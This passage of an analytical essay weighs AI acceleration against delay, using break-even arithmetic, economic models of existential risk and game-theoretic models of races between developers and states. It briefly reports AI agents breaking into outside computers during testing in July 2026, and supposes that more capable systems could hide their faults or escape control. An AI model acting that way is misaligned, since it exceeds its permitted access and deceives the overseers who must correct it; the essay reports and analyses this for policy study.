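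This is a stronger argument for acceleration than any appeal to progress in general, because the people who would gain most are often those effective altruists aim to help. Someone who is old, ill or poor has less to lose if AI goes badly and less time to wait for the risk to fall.

Economic growth strengthens the case against delay. At 2 percent growth a year, incomes double in about 35 years, and at 10 percent in about seven. By the World Bank's count, close to 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty during four decades of fast growth. If AI could bring similar growth to the poorest countries, a delay would keep many people poor for longer, and some of their children would die as a result.

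### The break-even point for a year's delay

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI would end all these deaths as soon as it arrived, and that every life counts equally. A year's delay then costs 60 million lives and extinction costs 8.2 billion, so for people now alive the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 percentage points.

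The same arithmetic converts the risk estimates in the previous section into delays. The last column of the table gives the longest delay worth accepting if it removed the risk completely, assuming that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of catastrophe | Expected deaths | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic in the 2023 study | 0.12% | 10 million | 2 months |
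| Median superforecaster | 0.38% | 31 million | 6 months |
| Median AI expert in the tournament | 3% | 246 million | 4 years |
| Ord | 10% | 820 million | 14 years |
| Median concerned participant in the 2023 study | 20% | 1.6 billion | 27 years |

If a delay removed only half the risk, it would justify waiting only half as long. The sceptics who also believe that AI will soon end disease and ageing therefore have good reason to oppose almost any slowdown. Few people hold both views. People who doubt that AI could overpower humanity often doubt that it could cure ageing too.

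If AI prevented half of all deaths, the break-even point would fall to 0.37 percentage points. If AI brought only ordinary medical progress, the people saved each year would be mostly old and might gain ten years each, while the average person would lose about forty years to extinction. Measured in years of life, the break-even point would then be under 0.2 points. A slow rollout makes less difference than it seems to, because even if new treatments take a decade to reach patients, a year's delay still moves the whole schedule back by a year.

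### How long to wait

Bostrom first considers a choice between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. On these assumptions, building it lengthens the average life if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If safe superintelligence would add only 20 years to each life, the limit is 33 percent.

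Developers could also wait and build later, so he then assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time. The table shows some of the delays that give living people the most expected years of life.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no delay | no delay | no delay | no delay |
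| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting is pointless if nobody uses the time to make AI safer, and if safety research moves very fast it soon finishes most of the job. The longest delays come in between. These assumptions imply that people should stop waiting once the risk has fallen to

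(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + k)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and k is the rate at which research shrinks the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives about 19 percent. Someone who starts at 20 percent soon gets there, and someone who starts at Ord's 10 percent should not wait at all.

Bostrom's calculation exaggerates the harm of a short delay. To match a life expectancy of 40 years, he gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. The real figure is about 1 in 130, because most people are young and face most of their risk later. With the real death rate, the best time to build under his formula is when the risk has fallen to about 6 percent. Starting from 20 percent, this takes eleven years instead of eight months. Today's population will age during the wait, which will raise the death rate, but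 even a rate of 1 percent gives a wait of nearly nine years. If the risk starts at Ord's 10 percent, the wait is between two and five years. Bostrom's method therefore supports a substantial delay at levels of risk that many effective altruists accept, provided that research makes progress at the assumed rate.

He also varies his assumptions about what people want. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, and this kind of caution lengthens the best delay. Caring less about the distant future also lengthens it, unless life after superintelligence is much better as well as longer. In that case, impatient people want superintelligence sooner.

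The timing of a pause may matter more than its length. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once developers have the finished system to study, then slow down after the easier problems are solved. He recommends moving quickly until such a system exists, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. The plan depends on developers recognising when to pause and being willing to do so, and on the system being safe to study. In the July 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into outside computers while developers were still testing the agents.

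Bostrom warns at the start of the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that it leaves out factors needed to decide which timing is best overall. He says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström nevertheless read the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Counting future people

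The largest omission is people not yet born. In the earlier example, extinction prevents a hundred trillion future lives. Dividing 60 million by that number gives a break-even point of 0.00006 percentage points. On these assumptions, a longtermist should accept a year's delay for almost any improvement in safety.

But other dangers continue during the delay. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-time risk of launching superintelligence with the risk that builds up each year from everything else. Ord's estimates for dangers other than AI come to about 7 percent over a century, or 0.07 percentage points a year. If a safe superintelligence would remove all of them, a longtermist should wait only while each year of delay lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.07 points. That threshold is a tenth of the break-even point for people now alive, but more than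 a thousand times the figure above.

Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. He also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept a larger risk. Safety research can then have the perverse effect of triggering a dangerous launch. If a developer will launch at any risk below 30 percent, a technique that cuts the risk from 40 to 25 percent leads it to launch when it otherwise would not have.

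### How much risk economic growth is worth

Lives saved by medicine and lives lost to extinction are easy to compare, but higher incomes need an exchange rate. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supplies one. In his first model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent for each year that people use it, and each year of use carries a fixed chance of killing everyone. A planner who wants the most expected well-being should continue as long as

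yearly chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Americans behave as if a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so the multiple is about 6. With a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, the left side is 6 percent, and the planner continues. As people get richer their lives become more valuable to them, and the planner stops when the multiple reaches 10.

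How soon the planner stops running AI depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, however rich a person is. The planner then runs AI for 40 years, consumption rises 55-fold, and humanity has a one-in-three chance of dying out. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57 percent and a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the planner never starts at either value of γ.

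In a second model, people take the whole risk at once. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that the planner should accept.

| γ | 10% yearly growth | Infinite income immediately | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The 7.1 percent figure for infinite income arises because well-being has a ceiling when γ is 2. The average American is already six-sevenths of the way there, so unlimited wealth can add only the last seventh and justifies at most a one-in-seven risk. Ordinary growth of 2 percent would provide about half of that gain anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent. Economists generally use values of γ above 1, and Jones finds the results for lower values unappealing because they imply that infinite income is worth any risk short of certain death.

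Poor people should accept more risk than the average American. If γ is 2 and the yearly chance of extinction is 2 percent, the average American would refuse to use AI at all. Someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly consumption, and should want AI to run until their consumption reaches about 86 percent of today's American average. This supports the accelerationist claim that caution is easier for the rich. But everyone in the model receives the same percentage rise in income, and AI might not raise the incomes of the poor at the same rate. Governments could also help the poor in ways that carry no risk of extinction.

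The last column shows why medicine matters so much more than money. A longer life does not lose its value the way a second car does, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk from 4.9 to 29 percent. Giving more weight to the future can raise it above 90 percent, because future generations would live longer too. This seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 conclusion because Jones's planner must take the gamble now or give up longer lives permanently. If humanity could have the same medicine more safely twenty years later, future generations would lose almost nothing by waiting. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until research has lowered the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for pauses. After correcting an error in his code in 2025, Houlden found that a pause is best for some settings.

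### Whether faster growth can be safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (first version by Aschenbrenner, 2020) that speed and safety may not conflict. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth may raise the danger for a while, but it ends this period sooner.

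Part of the argument is that faster growth shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the period ends when incomes have grown by a certain amount, which takes 50 years at today's pace. If each year carries a 0.1 percent risk, the total risk is about 5 percent. If growth doubles, the period lasts 25 years and the total falls to about 2.5 percent. The other part comes from the curvature that drives Jones's results. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption to stay safe. Risk then rises with technology for a time and later falls, as some kinds of pollution do when countries develop.

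This reasoning works well for dangers that last as long as the world stays in a certain condition, such as having nuclear arsenals, which carry some chance of war each year. It works badly when the danger comes from taking a particular step, as with most of the risk that Ord and Carlsmith describe. If building the first superintelligent system carries a 10 percent risk, building it sooner doesn't reduce that risk, and building it with less safety research done increases it. The model also concerns faster progress in technology generally, including protective technology, so its result doesn't support a policy that speeds up AI while alignment research stays at its present pace.

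### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

Governments already put a price on reducing the risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use figures of about $10 million or more to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

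Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply this standard to global catastrophes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the United States should spend far more on prevention even if it counts only the Americans alive today. They also think longtermists should use this argument in politics, because voters can accept it without agreeing to make large sacrifices for the distant future.

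The United States has about 340 million people. A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives in expectation. At $10 million per life, that would be worth $3.4 trillion. Lowering the chance by even one in a million would be worth $3.4 billion.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, makes a similar calculation. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent. In his central case, the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the risk from AI. In most of the cases he tried, the best amount was at least 1 percent of GDP, even with no weight on future generations.

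These figures depend on how much safety the money buys, and nobody has measured that. In his central case, Jones assumes that research could remove at most half the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. If the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend is zero. It would also be years before the field could sensibly spend one percent of American GDP, which is about $290 billion a year, or nearly $100 million for each researcher if 3,000 people work on alignment.

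Another objection is that economists estimate the value of a statistical life from small risks, and the estimates may not hold for large ones. A worker may want an extra $1,000 to face a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, but few households could pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent chance. Jones's model allows for this, since each further dollar becomes harder to give up, and it still gives large amounts. The complaint that agencies normally require evidence for the size of a risk is harder to answer. If agencies accepted a degree of belief instead, advocates for any cause could claim a high probability of disaster.

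The same method can also justify acceleration. About three million Americans die each year, and if AI would prevent those deaths, a year's delay costs $30 trillion. By contrast, a policy that gave up 1 percent of GDP for a year without delaying any medicine would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Cost-benefit analysis therefore supports spending on safety much more strongly than slowing AI down, unless the medical benefits turn out to be small or available without AI.

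### Acting on small probabilities

Many people distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous loss. Philosophers illustrate the problem with "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomical reward later. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. Some philosophers conclude that people should treat probabilities below a certain threshold as zero.

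Such a rule is hard to apply consistently. The chance of dying on a single short car journey is around one in several million, and a driver who ignored it every time would never wear a seat belt. Similarly, a thousand safety measures might each lower a risk by one in a hundred thousand and together lower it by a percentage point, but a government that dismissed each as negligible would adopt none of them. The objection is therefore strongest against Bostrom's 2003 argument, where almost all the value lies in lives that may never exist, and weak against estimates of 3 or 10 percent.

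In practice, nobody can be sure whether a given policy raises or lowers the risk. A pause might give researchers time, or it might move the work to less careful developers. Suppose a one-year pause has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one point and a 40 percent chance of raising it by one point. The expected reduction is 0.2 points, well short of the 0.73 points needed to make the pause worthwhile for people now alive if AI could end all deaths. A longtermist would still accept the pause, but with less confidence than the huge numbers seem to justify.

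### Speeding up some technologies and slowing others

All these calculations treat AI as one thing that arrives sooner or later. In 2002 Bostrom proposed delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers, which he called differential technological development. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, the order matters, because a vaccine is worth more if it arrives before the virus. In earlier work, Jones similarly found that a society may do best to redirect innovation towards saving lives as it grows richer.

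Narrow AI systems for designing drugs could ease the dispute. If they slowed ageing, people could wait longer for general superintelligence without dying first. Bostrom gives an example in which people expect age-related decline to slow by 90 percent within five years, and says that a wait of 50 years might then make sense. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusion more than most of the assumptions he varies.

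Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, aimed a version at accelerationists in *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants faster progress on technologies that make attacks harder, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims online. Like Andreessen, he distrusts central control, but he takes the danger from superintelligence seriously. In a follow-up in January 2025 he suggested that governments might need the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

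Either proposal can guide policy only if officials can tell protective technology from dangerous technology. This is sometimes easy. Air filters and sewage monitoring for new viruses help defenders and are almost useless to attackers, so a government can pay for more of both without settling any argument about AI.

Research is harder to sort, because the same work can reduce risk and add to it. In 2014 the American government stopped funding certain experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. It soon exempted some because scientists needed them to develop treatments and vaccines. Alignment research has had a similar problem. Safety researchers helped develop a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, which made language models better at following instructions. The method also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew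 more money into the race to build AI.

General-purpose AI is the hardest case, because one model can both write secure software and break into computers. Officials can't easily speed up the first ability while holding back the second, since both depend on understanding code. Once the model exists, a government can still treat the two uses differently, for instance by requiring its developer to give defenders access first, but this doesn't change how quickly companies build the next model.

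## How a race for the lead changes the risk

Working out how long humanity should wait is useful only if someone can enforce the wait. Several companies and at least two governments want to lead in advanced AI, and any of them that slows down may be overtaken. Effective altruists often argue that this competition increases the danger because it gives each developer a reason to skip precautions. Supporters of national AI leadership reply that a country far ahead of its rivals can take precautions without losing its lead. A model that Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2013 supports both claims, under different conditions.

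### A race between two developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, representing its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

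Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI as long as it works, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, that each knows the other's capability, and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − D, so that is what overtaking is worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

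s − D ≤ (1 − e) × s, which simplifies to s ≤ D ÷ e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of D ÷ e, or full safety if D is at least as large as e. The lead, D, is measured on the same scale as safety, so a lead of 0.3 equals 30 percent of the speed a team would gain by dropping every precaution. The table gives the chance of disaster.

| Lead (D) | Enmity 0.3 | Enmity 0.6 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
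| 0.1 | 67% | 83% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 50% | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team could win by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, but that would be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If the leader chose 0.8 instead, the second team could overtake at just under 0.5, which is better than the 0.32 it would get by staying behind. The leader has to take the extra risk, even though both teams would be better off if it could refuse without being overtaken.

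The loss is greatest when the teams are close. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2, and the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to its rival. If either team dropped out, the other could take every precaution, and the team that dropped out would get 0.5, more than either gets by racing. But each would rather the other conceded, and a team that promises to stay out can always start again.

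### Why more information can make a race more dangerous

To find the average risk, Armstrong and his co-authors draw each team's capability at random from 0 to a maximum, µ. A high µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners. They then compare three situations. The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
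|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more careful, because it might be cutting corners in a race it would have won anyway. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

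The order of the last two columns can change. When enmity and µ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent if two teams know each other's capabilities and 78 percent if each knows only its own. Openness about progress is therefore most dangerous when enmity is high.

Extra teams usually increase the risk because they narrow the gap between first and second place. The exception is a race where skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In such a race, with an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and lowering enmity through shared technology, joint projects and trust.

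### Races that depend partly on luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager instead make a higher score raise the probability of winning. A parameter they call decisiveness sets how much a given lead raises it. If one state's score is 0.1 higher than its rival's, it wins 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 5 and 99 percent of the time when decisiveness is 50.

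A race is less decisive when luck decides more of the outcome. Less decisive races are usually safer because states have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities is also less dangerous in these races. A state that learns it is far behind may give up, while one that learns it is close may gamble. In one simulation with high enmity, open knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than secrecy only when decisiveness was above about 6. Openness therefore benefits early research, when nobody knows what will work, but may not benefit the last stretch of a race.

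The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles as fast as it could instead of giving up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it.

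Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's tests are dangerous too, each state benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. Counting the loser's tests fits AI better, since the break-ins of July 2026 happened during testing. A democracy will also choose less safety if its rival is an autocracy that cares less about disasters, rather than another democracy.

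*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches a different conclusion about close races. In its model, a hostile state slightly behind the leader may use a risky technology early because it has no better chance of getting ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the state catches up. As in Binder's model, safety research can also backfire by prompting an earlier launch.

Effective altruists have paid for some of this research, including the work by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The models leave out a lot. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges that its model has only two identical players, neither of whom can choose to speed up safety research.

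### When cheaper computing buys safety

The models above assign each team's capability at random. In reality, developers buy much of their capability as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, and governments can affect its price. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when compute gets cheaper and developers can use it for either performance or safety.

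Three numbers determine the answer. One, α, is how quickly safety improves with the compute spent on it. Another, β, is the same for performance. The third, θ, is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by c, it multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by

c^(α − θβ).

Cheaper compute therefore makes identical developers safer if θ is below α ÷ β, and more dangerous if θ is above it. Suppose that α and β are both 0.5, and a developer that starts with a 10 percent chance of disaster quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. The risk falls to about 7 percent if θ is 0.5, but rises to about 14 percent if θ is 1.5. Nobody has measured θ for the most capable systems. θ would be low if customers bought only safe products, as they might with self-driving cars, and high if more capable systems became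 better at hiding their faults.

A government can also subsidise only one developer. In this model, a very large subsidy makes the race safe because the rivals can't keep up, so the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can have the opposite effect. The effect of halving one developer's compute price depended on which developer received the subsidy and on θ. Subsidising the more productive developer was best if θ was moderately high, and giving no subsidy was best if it was very high. Helping a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rival can backfire, since the rival may take less care in order to keep up.

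Jensen and colleagues found these patterns in many computer runs and have not proved them mathematically. The result about large subsidies holds only if the prize for winning stays the same however good the winner's system is. They acknowledge that if developers value performance for its own sake, a favoured developer might use its cheap compute to go faster.

### How much faster competing companies go

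Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies a similar model to three AI companies as they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies make this transition in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, it would take 69 months, with a 4 percent chance. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the results show how the model behaves and are not a forecast.

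The companies race because each wants the commercial prize for arriving first and bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In Gan's main case, the prize accounts for most of the extra risk, but it accounts for less than half if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent. A company that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

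Spending more on safety helps less than slowing down. If every company raised the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the racing risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Gan therefore doubts that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, will slow the race. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but doesn't limit the speed of development.

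If every company published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and the race would end. This differs from Armstrong's model, in which rivals learn how close they are but can't use each other's work. Real companies publish late or not at all, and foreign rivals can read whatever they publish.

### What people do in simulated races

Some researchers have studied the race through Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as the American and Chinese governments and as companies such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on almost 200 hours of play across 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

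In the games, companies usually began to race, and they often stressed safety to governments while giving it little priority internally. They tended to side with their own country. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed progress without stopping it. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate, which they usually did because governments stepped in. Players often deceived each other even after making an agreement.

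The evidence is what three lead facilitators told an independent interviewer from memory, and they were judging games they had helped to run. The designers also wanted to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, and the rules create a race between competing teams. Players may be bolder with imaginary armies than officials would be with real ones. The games show how a race could go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often that would happen.

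The facilitators became more worried that competition over AI could cause a war. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. In Armstrong's terms, such an agreement lowers enmity, which makes it easier for whoever is ahead to be careful.

### When a country would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when pausing would serve a country's own interest. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

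A simplified version of their calculation shows when keeping a pause is the better choice. Suppose that two countries are level, that winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both pause and give safety priority, each has an even chance of winning later, worth 0.5. If one breaks the pause and is then certain to win, but with a 15% chance of catastrophe, its expected payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C. Keeping the pause is better if C is above about 2.3, meaning that a catastrophe is more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning safely is good.

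Most people would say the end of humanity is far worse than that. But if racing carries only a 1 percent risk, C has to be above 49. At 0.12 percent, the median sceptic's estimate in the 2023 study, C has to be above about 416. Much of the disagreement about racing therefore comes from the earlier disagreement about the size of the risk. Trust also matters, because a country that expects its rival to race may gain nothing by pausing alone.

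In the full model, a country with a clear lead may pause while the one behind keeps racing. This happens when the leader expects to win anyway and the other country sees a chance to catch up. When the two are nearly even, both tend to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if they found falling behind a rival intolerable.

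### The case for keeping a long lead

The same models support staying ahead. If enmity is 0.6, raising the lead from 0.1 to 0.6 lowers the chance of disaster from 83 percent to zero. Leopold Aschenbrenner made this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays on competition with China. He thought a lead of a year or two, but not a month or two, would give the United States enough time to make superintelligence safe.

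Supporters of national leadership also argue that it matters who wins. An authoritarian government with superintelligence could crush opposition at home and dominate other countries, even if the technology worked perfectly. A careless winner would be more likely to cause the disaster that safety advocates fear. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank cited by Roussel and colleagues, warned that China would gain an enormous advantage if the United States stopped alone. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that competition between the two countries will intensify.

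Suppose that an American system would carry a 10 percent risk of disaster and a Chinese one 30 percent, and that the United States has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 14 percent. If the United States slows down, the risk from its system falls to 5 percent, but its chance of finishing first falls to 50 percent, and the overall risk rises to 17.5 percent. If Chinese developers are as careful as American ones and the Chinese system also carries a 10 percent risk, slowing down lowers the overall risk from 10 to 7.5 percent.

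This is a serious argument against slowing down alone, and anyone who proposes doing so should explain why a rival would not take over the lead. But fear of the rival also makes the race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.3, increasing enmity from 0.3 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from zero to 70 percent. The more convinced both governments are that losing would be intolerable, the longer the lead a country needs before it can be careful.

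### How large the American lead is, and whether it lasts

A lead can provide time for safety only if it is long enough and lasts. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a Stanford report that found the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months.

The gap looked larger in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, gave the leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 58 points on its main index. Xiaomi reported 46.3 points for its own model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of two Chinese competitors at 45 and 44. All three Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and a Chinese company may have a better model that it has not released. These figures also come from a different test than Stanford's, so they can't show that the gap has grown. Neither test measures how many months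 China would need to catch up, which is what matters for a pause.

The race between American companies is closer. Earlier that month, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic both scored 53 points on the same index. Even with a national lead over China, neither company has time to be careful if the other is about to overtake it. The lead would make AI safer only if the government required American companies to slow down together, or the companies agreed to do so.

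Theft could also shorten the lead, and a country that pauses for a year to make a model safe gives others more time to steal it. Theft of models and research secrets was among the most common events in Intelligence Rising. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet spying probably brought forward the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. A competitor can also train its own model on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. A thief would still need large numbers of chips to run a stolen model widely, so theft may not remove the whole lead.

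### Whether China is in the same race

Many people who argue for developing AI quickly assume that China is trying to build superintelligence first, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 2017 China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about using AI throughout industry, science and public services, which doesn't require superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to Roussel and colleagues, the chief executive of Alibaba has announced a roadmap towards artificial superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment.

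If China's government mainly wants to spread useful AI, the United States could slow its most dangerous work with less fear of losing. But American officials can't be sure of Chinese leaders' intentions, and those leaders could change course quickly, especially if they saw the United States approaching a decisive advantage. American scientists working on the atomic bomb faced similar uncertainty, and they hurried because they believed Germany might build one first. Albert Einstein, who had urged the US government to act, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

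### Whether a leader would use its lead for safety

In the 2013 model, a leader uses its whole lead for safety because it gains nothing from finishing further ahead. A real country can instead use its lead to sell better products, build better weapons or try to get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

History gives some reason for doubt. Physicists on the Manhattan Project calculated that a nuclear explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but some remained worried until after the first test. According to the former Pentagon analyst Daniel Ellsberg, whom Emery-Xu and colleagues cite, the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany had lost. The United States also kept building missiles after it discovered in 1961 that it had ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and it had produced more than a thousand by 1965.

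A country that leads in AI might behave differently, because a system that escaped its control would threaten it as well as its enemies. This is why the frontrunner in the Roussel model sometimes pauses. But a leader would have to believe in the danger to pause, and a government that dismissed the risk in order to win has little reason to stop once it is ahead. Supporters of leadership could address this doubt by saying in advance how large a lead would be enough and what precautions they would then take.

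### The language of racing

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), by the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, argues that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is taking place. Such language makes careful debate about safety look like a luxury and encourages people to see other countries as threats. It can also start a real race, in which developers have a reason to cut corners on safety. If one side wins, power may end up in very few hands. The paper urges AI researchers to describe the technology as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

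In Armstrong's model, talk of a race would raise enmity. It may also make small leads seem more decisive than they are. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles had both effects on the United States. Still, governments that are already competing won't stop because researchers choose different words, and an official who believes a rival is close behind has a duty to say so. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning about such talk is most useful when the evidence of a race is weak.

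Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, examines how officials and companies use this language to oppose regulation. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Abiri calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, regulation slows innovation a great deal, and winning without safeguards makes a country more secure.

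He rejects all three. Leads disappear within months, as the Stanford figures suggest. Well-designed rules can help companies by clarifying what the law requires. A country that removes safeguards makes it easier for its enemies to spread disinformation, attack computer systems and develop biological weapons. It may also eventually deploy an AI system that nobody can control. If every country does the same, all of them become less safe.

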